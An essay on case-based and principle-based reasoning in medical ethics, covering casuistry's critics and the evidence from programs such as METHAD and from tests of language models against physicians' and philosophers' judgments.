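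The last step is to say how certain the verdict is. Casuists claim only that their conclusions are probable. Jonsen and Toulmin compare a moral argument to a rope, which gets its strength from many strands together. A committee that thought age was just a sign of maturity might recommend respecting the girl's refusal. It should add that her case is far from both paradigms, and that anyone who thinks legal majority matters in itself could reasonably disagree.

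### When verdicts conflict

People who judge enough cases will sometimes find that their verdicts conflict. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have a model of how people respond to such conflicts, which they call Moral Consistency Reasoning. Their main example is Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while fleeing the Nazis. The mother wanted to surrender him, because the Germans would murder the whole family if they learned it had sheltered him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She was repelled by the idea of anyone handing Marius over, could see no morally relevant difference between him and Jan, and changed her mind.

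Her two verdicts were about different people, so they did not contradict each other logically. Campbell and Kumar call them practically inconsistent, meaning that they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. Someone who notices such a conflict can revise the verdict that is harder to defend, or look for a relevant difference between the cases and test it on new ones.

For example, a doctor might want to transfuse the girl but be unwilling to amputate another 16-year-old's leg against her will, even if the operation would improve her chances by just as much. He explains that amputation does lasting physical damage and a transfusion doesn't. A colleague then asks about a 16-year-old who refuses a bone marrow transplant from a father who abused her. The transplant would do no lasting physical damage, but the doctor would hesitate to force it on her too. So he needs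 to find another difference or reconsider his verdict on the transfusion.

This procedure stops once the conflict is gone, and it applies directly only to pairs of similar cases. It is little help to the student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to look after his mother or join the Free French. The student had good reasons to do both but could do only one, and he wasn't treating like cases differently.

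Consistency Reasoning Casuistry, a method from 2019, keeps this way of removing conflicts and then draws general rules from the remaining verdicts. As in the common law, each decision produces a tentative rule. The rule from Jan's case might be that a family may put itself at risk to help someone in unprovoked danger, as long as it has a considerable chance of surviving. People can apply the rule directly to later cases that clearly fit it, and they need analogies only when no rule clearly fits.

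If a rule gives the wrong answer in a new case, people can narrow the rule. Lawyers call this distinguishing. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set two requirements for it. The new rule must consist of the old one plus a further condition, and it must still justify the decision in the original case.

The case of the four-year-old might supply the rule that doctors may give minors the blood they need despite religious objections. Adding "unless the patient understands the risk and has made the belief her own" would protect the girl's refusal. This change meets both of Raz's conditions, since doctors would still treat the four-year-old. The adult's case might supply the rule that doctors should respect a refusal by any patient who understands the risk. Adding "if she is an adult" also meets both conditions, but it would remove the rule's protection of the girl's refusal. Raz's conditions exclude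 some changes, such as adding "unless her parents object" to the first rule, which would deny the four-year-old blood. But they leave the committee with the same choice it faced when specifying principles.

Making verdicts more consistent also does not guarantee that they become more accurate. Marius's mother could have made hers consistent by deciding that the family in Oslo should surrender her son. Suppose that two yes-or-no cases really are alike and a committee has given them opposite answers, so exactly one answer is right. If the committee changes the wrong answer, both will be right, but if it changes the right one, both will be wrong. If the probability of its changing the wrong one is *q*, the expected number of right answers is 2*q*, which is more than the one it started with only if *q* is above one half. So the method improves accuracy only if people can tell, more often than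 not, which of their conflicting verdicts is the mistake.

### Who chooses the cases

John Arras set out his objections to casuistry in 1991 and later revised them. One is that casuists say a lot about how to interpret cases and little about how to select them. Doctors and policymakers mostly decide which problems bioethicists discuss. Arras cites feminist critics who argue that bioethics has therefore neglected other problems, such as the unequal treatment of women in health care. Case descriptions are similarly biased, because they often give the senior doctor's view and leave out what nurses and social workers saw.

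The choice of paradigms can be just as one-sided. A surgeon who has watched a teenager die for lack of blood will probably start from a different case than a chaplain who has counselled someone after a forced transfusion.

Interviews that Braunack-Mayer conducted in 1993 with general practitioners in South Australia suggest that this is a real danger. Jonsen and Toulmin had based their claim that everyday moral reasoning is casuistic largely on their experience with the National Commission, and she wanted better evidence. She asked 15 doctors about ethical problems in their work. The 13 usable interviews contained 84 anecdotes, of which 49 illustrated a rule and 25 made their point through how things had turned out. One doctor, explaining why he never tells patients how long they have left, described a woman with lung cancer who was still alive two and a half years after someone at a hospital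 had given her a few months to live.

Much like casuists, the doctors paid attention to detail, compared cases and stated maxims, but they often lacked clear paradigms. Their stories came mostly from their own practices, and at most a few colleagues had heard them, so hardly anyone could have said that the doctor was wrong.

This was a small group of volunteers, and people naturally tell stories when an interviewer asks for an example. Still, any doctor could easily mistake a vivid memory for a settled case. A committee could reduce this risk by having each member write down the cases that come to mind before the discussion starts, then keeping only those whose verdicts everyone accepts.

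### Hidden principles

Arras also argues that nobody can compare cases without principles that determine which similarities matter. His example is whether surgeons may take organs from babies born with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain and soon die. Supporters compare these babies to brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Opponents compare them to fetuses that can't survive, and the National Commission did not allow research that would shorten the lives of such fetuses. Both comparisons are reasonable, and choosing between them requires views about what death is, what makes someone a person, and whether it is acceptable to use one patient to save another.

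Stevens (2016) describes a related difficulty in legal reasoning: judges can always find some similarity and some difference between two cases. They need a reason to think a given difference matters, and that reason will usually apply to other cases as well.

This objection seems decisive against the radical casuists, whom Arras calls "hard core" and who treat principles as mere summaries. It is much weaker against moderate casuistry, in which principles help people compare cases and the cases show how much weight each principle has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, Jonsen came to accept that principles can help justify a verdict, while Beauchamp and Childress came to accept that casuistry is important in formulating and applying principles.

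It weakens casuistry even less as a heuristic. A nurse may recognize that two patients are alike without being able to state the principle she is using, and her verdicts may still be accurate. But nobody can check the principle until it is stated. In the girl's case, the decision to list legal majority as a feature would rest on an unstated principle that age matters in itself. Writing down a reason for each feature takes a few minutes and would make that principle explicit.

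Hidden principles also limit how much agreement casuistry can produce. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* argues that attention to cases is unlikely to produce consensus unless people also agree about the goods at stake. ("Phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.) Two doctors might agree about the adult and the four-year-old but disagree about the girl, because one sees refusal as a way to protect a patient's interests and the other sees it as a patient's right.

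But people can sometimes agree about a comparison without agreeing on the moral theory behind it. Members of a New York State task force on surrogate motherhood had different theories of why the practice might be wrong, but Arras reports that they could agree the contracts were a form of "baby selling". That was enough for them to make a recommendation.

### The pull of precedent

If the paradigms are wrong, casuistry will spread their mistakes to new cases. A casuist in 1803 might have treated Thomas Percival's approval of deceiving gravely ill patients as settled, and gone on to justify deceiving patients who were less ill.

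Arras concedes that casuistry may have conservative tendencies, but replies that precedents can also support reform. In 1986 the US Supreme Court upheld laws against homosexual acts in *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, drawing on earlier decisions about contraception, abortion and pornography in the home, and on a principle of individual liberty like John Stuart Mill's. The court reached his conclusion 17 years later. Arras adds that principles do not always prevent prejudice either, since philosophers believed for centuries in equal respect without applying it to women.

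The Blackmun example is less reassuring than it looks. The majority had the same precedents and reached the opposite verdict, so the precedents did not correct their mistake. Blackmun may have reached his own verdict largely because of his principle of liberty. Arras himself thinks an objection he takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas is harder to answer, namely that powerful people shape the consensus on which casuists rely. If doctors have always given orders to nurses, for example, a casuist may treat that arrangement as settled when it only reflects who was in charge.

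An ethics committee could check for this kind of error by occasionally asking whether it would accept each of its paradigms if the case were new to it. Comparing the committee's verdicts with a casuist's may not reveal the error, since both may have learned from the same famous cases.

### Cases with no near neighbour

Some cases do not resemble any settled case. In *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, Lysdahl, Oortwijn and colleagues (2016) assessed how well six methods deal with the ethics of complicated treatments and health programmes. HTA stands for health technology assessment, which advises health services on what to provide. They judged casuistry "hardly applicable" to four of the five kinds of complexity they considered, partly because an intervention with many interacting parts is unlikely to have a close match. They rated principlism no better. Their assessment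 relied on the literature and their own experience, not on trials of the methods.

They also warn that a poor analogy can settle a question before anyone has examined it. If a health service regards obesity as a metabolic disease, it may overlook psychological and social causes that matter for treatment. It is hard to find a comparison for substance abuse that allows for both illness and weakness of will, so the choice of comparison largely determines the answer.

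The nearest-case model makes this mistake easy, because there is always a nearest case, however far away it is. A committee could guard against this by setting a maximum distance in advance. With three features scored from 0 to 1, the greatest possible distance is 3, and the committee might rely only on precedents within 0.5 of the new case. Neither of the girl's two paradigms would qualify, though the 17-year-old's case would. Raising the limit would give the committee more answers, but probably less reliable ones.

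A larger stock of settled cases would also help, whether people search it themselves or give it to a language model, as some researchers have tried. There may be no settled cases for a new technology. A committee that finds none within its limit could fall back on principles, which at least apply to cases nobody has seen before.

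## How closely the methods have matched expert judgment

The easiest way to find out how closely a moral method matches expert judgment is to build it into a computer program and run it on dozens of cases. Researchers have done this with both principlism and casuistry, but the tests are small, and a result such as "75% agreement" is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers counted agreement.

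### Scoring a match

The simplest score is the share of cases in which the method and the proxy give the same verdict. If verdicts are numbers from 0 (don't treat) to 1 (treat), a tester can also report the average distance between the two verdicts. These scores can rank methods differently. If 0.5 or above counts as a recommendation to treat, a method that gives 0.45 when the experts gave 0.6 has the wrong verdict but is only 0.15 away, while a method that gives 0.55 when the experts gave 1.0 has the right verdict but is 0.45 away.

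Either score needs a baseline. If the experts favoured treatment in 70 cases out of 100, a program that always recommended treatment would score 70% without considering a single fact about the patients. One common correction is a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each said yes at the same rate as before but to cases picked at random. If both say yes half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. If both say yes 70% of the time, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of about 0.4.

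When a program learns from examples, testers also hold some cases back from training and report its score on those separately. Otherwise, it could get a perfect score by memorizing the answers.

### How often experts agree with each other

Experts disagree with one another, which limits how closely a method can match their judgments. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 25 US physicians to choose between two medically reasonable options in each of 50 cases, such as detaining a psychiatric patient or letting the patient go home. The physicians' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.244. If the first and second options were about equally popular overall, two physicians picked at random would have agreed on about 62% of the cases (0.5 + 0.244 × 0.5). The typical case split the panel 18 to 7.

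A program that always gave the majority's answer would agree with the physicians more often than they agree with each other, but it would still disagree with everyone in the minority. If every case split the physicians 75 to 25, pairs of them would agree about 62% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.62), and the program would agree with the average physician 75% of the time. If some cases were easier and others harder, but pairs still agreed 62% of the time overall, the program would do slightly worse. So 75% is about the highest score any method could get against individual physicians on these cases. A method could get a perfect score against the panel's majority verdict, but that test would penalize it as much for missing a 13–12 decision as for missing a unanimous one.

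The researchers designed the cases to be hard, and their reviewers rejected 60 of 110 candidates, partly to ensure that each case they kept involved a real conflict of values. Physicians would surely agree more often about ordinary cases. The results also may not apply to clinical ethicists, who might agree more often than physicians because they have read the same books, or less often because they have thought of more objections.

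Some of the disagreement arises before anyone weighs the principles against each other. Eight physicians marked whether each option in the same 50 cases promoted, violated or was neutral towards each of the four principles. Pairs of them gave the same mark only 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought the option promoted or violated the principle and the other thought it was neutral. They seldom gave opposite marks. This suggests that finding the relevant principles, which looks like one of the easier steps in principlism, is a significant source of inconsistency.

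### METHAD

In 2022, a team at the Technical University of Munich published METHAD, which gives advice on whether to go ahead with a medical treatment. It is one of the most direct tests of principlism so far. The user enters up to 20 facts about the case, including the patient's capacity to decide, the treatment's risks and likely effect on length and quality of life, and how well any advance directive fits the situation. The designers left out justice because there is no agreed theory of how to share medical resources and countries' health systems differ too much.

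The program is a "fuzzy cognitive map", a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts, some for principles and one for the recommendation. Each connection has a positive or negative weight. For example, greater capacity to decide raises the autonomy node's value, and a loss of quality of life lowers the non-maleficence node's value. Each node adds up its weighted inputs, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and passes it on. The program repeats this until the numbers settle, then reports the value of the recommendation node.

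The designers set the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the answers supplied, combines them into new sets, and occasionally makes a random change. The answers came from published collections of cases. Where a book gave no solution, the team's own ethicists decided what an ethics committee would most likely have said.

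The designers trained the program on two-thirds of the 69 cases and tested it on the rest, and did this three times with a different third held back each time. METHAD agreed with the supplied answers in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the held-back cases, with average distances of 0.11 and 0.23 respectively. *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022) describes the match with the ethicists as fairly good. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) calls 75% a good result for a pilot study but says hospitals would need a much higher figure.

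The drop from 92% to 75% is not surprising, because the program had 54 weights to set and each training set had about 46 cases. With more weights than cases, it could easily fit accidental features of the cases it had seen. This is the problem of variance, which simple heuristics avoid.

Chance also affects a score on so few cases. If the 69 held-back verdicts are independent, the 95% margin of error is

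1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 69) ≈ 0.10

so the program's true accuracy on cases of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 85%. That is better than tossing a coin. Whether it is better than always recommending treatment depends on how many of the answers favoured treatment. If 65% of them did, the program's advantage over that crude rule would be within the margin of error.

The verdicts may not be independent, however. The designers added slightly altered copies of some cases, changing one value at a time so that the program could learn which facts made a difference. This is a sensible way to teach a program from few examples, but it can spoil the test. If an original is in the training set and its copy is in the held-back set, the program has almost seen the answer already. The designers describe balancing the sets by type of case, but they don't describe keeping each original together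 with its copies. Suppose that 18 of the 69 held-back verdicts were on cases with a near-twin in training, and the program got all 18 right. It would then have needed to get only about 34 of the other 51 right, or two-thirds, to score 75% overall. (A copy could also lower the score, if the one change reversed the verdict and the program repeated the original answer.)

The results varied a good deal between types of case:

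| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on held-back cases | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% | 0.18 |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% | 0.17 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Pregnancy, abortion and beginning of life | 8 | 68% | 0.25 |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% | 0.32 |
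| Mental health | 3 | 27% | 0.30 |

Three mental health cases are too few to tell us much. The high score for refusals is more interesting, because refusals were originally METHAD's worst problem. When a competent adult refused a very beneficial treatment, as in the textbook example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, the program's recommendation to treat was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most of the training cases, a large benefit with little risk coincided with a decision to treat, and the patient usually wanted the treatment too. There were too few refusals for the program to learn that a competent patient's refusal can outweigh everything else. The designers corrected this by adding variations in which autonomy decided the case.

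The repair seems to have worked, but the 92% isn't an independent test of it, because the designers found the fault by looking at the program's answers to refusals and then added more refusals to the data. An independent test would use refusals that were new to both the designers and the program. The episode also shows that a method can do well on average and still be badly wrong about one kind of case. If only 2 of the 69 cases had been refusals, METHAD could have overridden both patients and lost just three percentage points.

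Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, made three criticisms of METHAD. Users have to enter subjective numbers, so two nurses could get different advice about the same patient. METHAD's designers treated 0.5 and above as approval, which leaves no neutral midpoint and, Coin and Dubljević think, biases the results towards intervention. The program gives consequences too much influence, since it counts good and bad outcomes under separate principles and leaves out fairness.

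The first criticism seems the most important. The designers entered the test numbers themselves, so the 75% doesn't account for the errors a busy nurse would make in describing a patient. The missing midpoint matters less as a source of bias, since few recommendations would be exactly 0.5. It would still help if the program could decline to answer. A hospital could treat everything between 0.4 and 0.6 as undecided and send those cases to a committee.

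METHAD's score also doesn't measure how much the principles contributed. The designers could find out by training a second program on the same 20 facts, without nodes for beneficence, non-maleficence or autonomy. If it matched the ethicists equally well, the success would be due to the choice of facts. Having a second team of ethicists answer the 69 cases would also help. A program that scored 75% would be close to a human expert if the two teams agreed on 78% of the cases, but far behind if they agreed on 98%.

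### Stated weights and actual verdicts

METHAD's designers inferred weights from verdicts. Katie Page worked in the other direction in *The four principles*, asking 94 first-year psychology students in Queensland how much they valued each principle and testing whether their answers predicted their verdicts.

She treated confidentiality and truth-telling as separate principles, which made six, and had the students compare all 15 pairs. For each pair, the students said which principle mattered more and by how much, on a scale up to 9. A standard procedure turned each student's answers into six weights that add up to 1. On average, non-maleficence got 0.25 and the others got between 0.12 and 0.16. Individuals differed widely, and one student gave confidentiality 0.47 and non-maleficence only 0.07.

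The students also read four scenarios, about IVF, a doctor's confidentiality, the end of life, and a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses. They rated how ethical the action in each was and said whether they would do the same. None of the 24 correlations between weights and ethical ratings was statistically significant. The correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.12, so even the largest would explain only about 3% of the variation in the ratings. If the weights had guided the students' verdicts, those who valued autonomy highly should have judged the end-of-life case differently from those who didn't.

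With 94 people, a correlation has to be about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak connection. It would probably have found a strong one unless the weights were mostly noise, and the students' inconsistent answers give some reason to think they were noisy. Someone who says that A matters twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, should say that A matters six times as much as C. The procedure measures this kind of inconsistency with an index, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is random answering. The recommended limit is 0.10, and the students averaged 0.32. Leaving out the least consistent students didn't change the average weights, but this doesn't show that each student's weights were reliable.

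Page prefers the explanation that psychologists lack a model of how people use principles when they decide. She also suggests that the details of a case may change how much each principle matters. Principlists would predict this, because Beauchamp and Childress deny that the principles have fixed weights. So the result isn't evidence against principlism as a guide to what people ought to decide. The students hadn't learned to specify or balance principles, and nobody compared their verdicts with a proxy for ideal judgment, so the study doesn't show whether using the principles would have made them more accurate.

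The study does count against filling a spreadsheet with the weights that committee members give the principles in general. If the members were like Page's students, the spreadsheet's results would have little to do with the members' own judgments about the patients.

### Programs that learn from cases or compare them

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe two earlier programs. One is JEREMY, a utilitarian calculator named after Jeremy Bentham. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get from an action, from +2 to −2, and how likely this is. The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone and picks the action with the highest total. Anderson and colleagues moved on from utilitarianism because most ethicists think it gives wrong answers, such as that it is right to kill one person to save five.

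Their second program, MedEthEx, uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles to answer one question, whether a doctor should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The user states whether the decision is fully autonomous, how much harm the treatment would prevent and how much it would improve the patient's life. The first input has two possible values and the others have three each, so there are 18 possible cases.

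The program learned from four of the 18 cases. In one, a patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the doctor should accept this. In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer, and the doctor should try again. The rule the program derived covered the other 14 cases. Under this rule, the doctor should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

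This rule is sensible, and Anderson and colleagues think it supports reflective equilibrium, because the program drew a plausible principle from judgments about particular cases. They also think it fits Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. But the test was easier than "14 new cases out of 18" suggests. Under the rule, the doctor accepts the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases, so a program that always accepted would get 61% right. A simpler rule, to try again whenever the decision isn't fully autonomous, would get 16 right, or 89%. The learned rule does better only in the two cases where the patient's reasoning is faulty but very little is at stake.

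The right answers came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on the project, whose views the researchers considered typical of the field. They acknowledge that a program can learn such a rule only where the experts agree. The user also has to make the hardest judgment, which is whether a refusal is "fully autonomous". One criterion is that the refusal doesn't rest on values that will probably change. Nobody could be sure of this about a 16-year-old Jehovah's Witness, and the program isn't meant for minors or for forced treatment anyway.

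The best-known casuistic programs have been tested differently. TRUTH-TELLER, which Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built in the 1990s, takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes out their morally relevant similarities and differences. Professional ethicists gave these comparisons middling marks. McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, takes a description of an ethical problem in engineering and lists the past cases and the rules of a professional code that bear on it. McLaren compared these lists with the cases and rules that the ethics board of a US engineers' society had cited in its own opinions. SIROCCO's lists matched them more closely than those of an ordinary text-search program.

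Neither program decides what anybody should do. Their tests measured how well they find and compare precedents, which a casuist does before reaching a verdict, whereas the tests of METHAD and MedEthEx scored verdicts. These results therefore do not show whether principlism or casuistry is more accurate. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to run both methods on the same cases and score the verdicts against the same proxy.

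### Language models' verdicts

Language models can take a case described in ordinary words, so nobody has to convert it into 20 numbers first. In 2023, Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section that her doctor thinks she and the baby need. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph under each of the four principles but did not recommend either course. Meier thinks the lack of a recommendation is a serious drawback, since doctors sometimes need a definite answer.

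That complaint now looks out of date. Chandak and colleagues gave their 50 cases to 12 language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. Even when the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, about 99% of the responses recommended one of the two options. Each model answered each case ten times, and in 82% of the cases the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times.

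The models were as consistent on cases that divided the physicians as on cases that didn't. This worries the researchers, because a patient advised by a single model won't learn that many doctors would advise the opposite. But consistency is not a fault if the aim is to match as many physicians as possible. If 72% of them favour one option, a model that always recommends it agrees with 72% of them. A model that imitates their disagreement, by recommending that option 72% of the time and the other 28% of the time, agrees with a randomly chosen physician only about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). It is probably better to give the majority's verdict and report how divided the experts are.

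Chandak and colleagues compared models with physicians mainly by their priorities. Their method is the weighted sum of principles run backwards. For each case, they recorded how the two options differed under each principle, from −2 to +2, and then found the weights that best explained a judge's choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = *w*_A Δ_A + *w*_B Δ_B + *w*_N Δ_N + *w*_J Δ_J

Here Δ_A is the difference in autonomy, and likewise for beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The researchers then converted the weights to percentages that add up to 100. As a group, the physicians gave autonomy 43.7%. Eight of the models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, were further from the group's priorities than 95% of the physicians were, and each gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

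These shares depend heavily on who decides which principles an option promotes or violates. When the researchers used other physicians' judgments instead, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only 2 ranked all four in the same order as before. The models furthest from the physicians were mostly the same, so that finding is more reliable than any particular percentage.

METHAD also began by giving too little weight to refusals, and Meier makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT. In the caesarean case, ChatGPT treated overriding the woman for her own sake as ethically equivalent to overriding her for the baby's sake, although a competent adult is normally free to take risks that affect only herself. METHAD's mistake came from a shortage of refusals in its training data. The language models may underweight refusals for a different reason, or perhaps none of them is wrong by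 the standards of another country, since the physicians in the 2026 study all worked in the US, mostly at academic medical centres. Either way, a hospital considering any of these systems should test it on refusals first rather than rely on an average score.

Consistency is also useful only if the model responds to the right features of a case. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the cases without changing their meaning, three leading models changed their recommendations less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when nothing had changed. When they reversed the morally important details, the models changed their recommendations 23% of the time. This is evidence that the models were responding to more than the wording. But a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

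### Language models' reasons

Researchers have begun to grade a model's reasons separately from its verdict, because a model can reach the experts' verdict for bad reasons or miss it despite listing all the right ones. Knowing what the principles mean is easier than applying them. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) has 2,182 multiple-choice questions about the principles and 1,466 open-ended questions that ask a model to apply them. More than one principle is involved in 13.1% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 58.1% of the open-ended ones. A model could therefore do very well on the multiple-choice questions without weighing principles against each other.

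Chandak and colleagues checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the principles on both sides of each case. The explanations covered 86% of these principles on average, so the models that gave little weight to autonomy were not simply failing to recognize it. A model, like a person, can mention a principle that has no effect on its decision. Meier adds that a chatbot's stated justification may not be the cause of its answer. METHAD gives no arguments, but anyone can inspect its weights.

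The most detailed dispute about models' reasons concerns MoReBench, a 2025 set of 1,000 mostly non-medical moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers listed what a good analysis should include. A language model then judged whether other models' essays met these criteria, and even the best models scored only about 75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this result is too pessimistic. An essay that develops one line of argument will leave out some relevant considerations, even if its author is aware of them. So they gave models the philosophers' task of writing lists of criteria. The lists from three leading models contained between 84% and 89% of the points on the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. For example, some required an essay both to mention a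 consideration and to explain how it affected the overall argument. After models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the average score for the same essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The original scores do seem to have understated what the models knew, but it is less clear that the new scores show good moral reasoning. A very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, wrote lists that contained 81% of the philosophers' points, although its essays had scored only 54%. If a model that small does almost as well as the leading ones, the task may mostly measure the ability to produce a long list. The rewritten criteria may also be less demanding if they no longer require explaining how a consideration affects the conclusion, which is a large part of moral reasoning.

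Points found only in the models' lists also outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. But about four-fifths of this surplus was general advice about reasoning well, such as admitting uncertainty, framing the dilemma fairly and suggesting practical steps. Among points about consequences, harms and benefits, slightly more were found only in the philosophers' lists than only in the models' lists.

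None of these scores has a human baseline. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that until people have written the same essays, nobody can tell whether meeting 60% of the philosophers' criteria is better or worse than a person would do. The most useful comparison would be with essays by other philosophers, graded blind by the same judge. If those philosophers scored 70%, the models would already be at their level, and the missing 30% would mostly reflect the number of reasonable ways to analyse a hard case.

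## Tools that bring the verdict closer to considered judgment

People who apply principlism or casuistry carefully can still overlook a consideration, misunderstand the facts, favour their own interests, be swayed by the order in which they read the cases, or forget a relevant precedent. Consistency Reasoning Casuistry is a tool for conflicting verdicts, and researchers have proposed other tools for each of these errors. But most of the evidence shows only that a tool changes people's judgments, not whether it makes them better or worse.

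A tool helps only if it reverses more wrong verdicts than right ones. Suppose a committee gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a new tool leads it to change its verdict in 20. If those 20 are a random selection, we would expect 14 right verdicts to become wrong and 6 wrong ones to become right, leaving 62 right. Nobody can count the two kinds of reversal without a proxy for the ideal judgment.

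A tool can also leave members' verdicts unchanged and only help them rationalize those verdicts. The committee then writes longer reports and its members feel surer, but their verdicts are no more accurate. To detect this, members can privately record their verdict and their confidence in it before they use the tool. If, over dozens of cases, using the tool raises their confidence but hardly ever changes their verdicts, it is probably producing rationalizations, unless nearly all the verdicts were right to begin with.

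Of the tools for people discussed here, only retrieving past cases has made judgments more accurate by an outside standard, and those judgments were about online comments. Veil-of-ignorance reasoning has the next best evidence, because it removed an influence that most people would call a bias. The other tools either have changed verdicts or arguments or have not been properly tested.

### Omitted considerations

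The simplest remedy for forgetting something is a checklist that takes people through a case in stages. It can make deliberation more dependable because steps are harder to skip. Applied ethicists recommend many such procedures, and mapping them onto a common set of twelve stages makes it easier to see what each procedure leaves out. Doctors using a checklist for the girl who refuses blood might establish the facts, list everyone affected and look for a third option before anybody proposes a verdict. They would then test the verdict against similar cases and review it after she leaves hospital.

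The choice of checklist can cause omissions. Methods for analysing clinical cases fall into at least nine families, including principlism, casuistry, pragmatism and feminist ethics, which direct attention to different things. Principlists look for a dilemma, or conflict between obligations. Feminist and care ethicists object that this assumes too much at the start and leaves out wider questions about what makes a life go well. Only some methods cover emotions and who has power over whom. Doctors who used only a principlist checklist might never ask whether the nurse who knows the girl best felt able to speak in front of the surgeon. Using two checklists from different families would reduce this risk, but it would take longer, and people who have to work through forty items may stop thinking about any of them.

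The nine families classify methods by what people do when they use them, not by how often the methods lead to good verdicts. Some evidence about accuracy comes from language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jin and colleagues gave models cases where breaking a rule might be acceptable. Models that reasoned through the case in steps predicted people's judgments better than models with an ordinary prompt. However, this gain in accuracy was measured against what ordinary people think. It also may not carry over to people, who might go through the same steps without being told to.

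Another way to find omissions is to compare lists from different kinds of author. Zhu and Lazar found that philosophers and language models each miss points that the other includes. A committee could write its own list first and then ask a model what is missing. If members saw the model's list first, they might simply accept it.

To see whether members are using a checklist to make excuses for their views, a committee can look at the considerations they add after forming those views. If a member who favours transfusion adds five considerations and all five support it, the evidence may be one-sided. But if a colleague who opposes transfusion uses the same checklist and adds five points against it, both are probably using the checklist to collect arguments for their own side.

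A committee can also lack a point of view, which simulated panels are meant to supply. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had a language model play two panels of six characters, who debated how to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. The characters made opening statements, replied to each other and voted by secret ballot on four policies. Both panels included a nurse, a disability-rights advocate, a consequentialist and a virtue ethicist. One also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, while the other had a Kantian and a legal adviser.

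Both panels chose the same policy, which ranked patients by prognosis and settled ties with a lottery weighted towards people from deprived areas and health service staff. But the second panel talked more about legal risk, public trust and the moral injury to staff, and the four characters who sat on both panels all changed their final positions. Zohny takes this as evidence that a panel's membership can affect its outcome. That is plausible, but Zohny ran only one debate with each panel. The model's answers are partly random, so some of the shift might have appeared if the same panel had debated twice. Nobody scored the verdicts for accuracy. A simulated panel seems useful for finding objections, but a committee shouldn't count the agreement of six characters as six opinions when one model played them all.

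### Ignorance, confusion and bias

A complete list of considerations is little help to someone who is too tired or too prejudiced to weigh them properly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a way to predict what people would decide if they were informed, clear-headed and impartial. Their example is the choice between two patients who need the same kidney, and the procedure has seven steps:

1. Ask members of the public and medical staff to describe the moral problem.
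2. Ask which features of a patient should affect the choice and which should not.
3. Edit the answers to remove duplicates, clear up vague wording and add features that ethicists consider relevant. Then check the edited list with new participants.
4. Write pairs of patients in which the features conflict, so that one is younger, for example, and the other has waited longer.
5. Ask people which patient should get the kidney.
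6. Use machine learning to build a model of each person's choices.
7. Test the model on new pairs and improve it.

The last stage is to correct the model for ignorance, confusion and partiality.

In early surveys, the vast majority of participants agreed that race, gender, religion, wealth and political beliefs should not matter. Almost all agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should matter. They were divided over mental health, criminal records and the number of dependents. These answers give the model a starting list, but people may be wrong about what is relevant.

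In the fifth step, participants make choices instead of assigning weights because people seem to be better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each one matters. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which helps show which differences they consider too small to count.

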